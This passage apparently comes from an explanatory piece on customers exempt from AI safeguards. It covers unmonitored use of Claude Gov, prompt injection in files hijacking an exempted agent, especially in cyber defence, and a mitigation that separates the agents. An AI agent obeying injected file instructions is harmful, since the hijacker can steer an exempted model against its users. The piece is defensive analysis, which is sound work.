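The customer's records matter most when the developer has no records it can read. This is the case for customers with zero data retention and for those who hold their own records under Anthropic's newer system. It was also the case for Claude Gov, a version of Claude that refuses fewer requests related to national security and is meant for people with US security clearance. Anthropic wrote in February that it didn't monitor how people used Claude Gov.

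Customers also decide what their agents read, so a prompt injection in a file could hijack an agent that has an exemption. Anthropic considers such a hijacking very unlikely to help anyone make biological weapons. According to rud.is, one of its reasons is that if hijacking agents on a large scale were practical, thieves would already be doing it to get free use of Anthropic's models.

The argument is weaker for cyber defence, where analysts routinely give agents files that attackers wrote. A customer can reduce the danger by using one agent to examine suspicious files and another, with no access to those files, to write and run exploits.

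The customer needs a substitute in case the developer suspends the build during an emergency. If the customer follows Hugging Face's advice and keeps its own model ready, it should apply the same storage and network rules to that model, because the model's developer can't switch it off.
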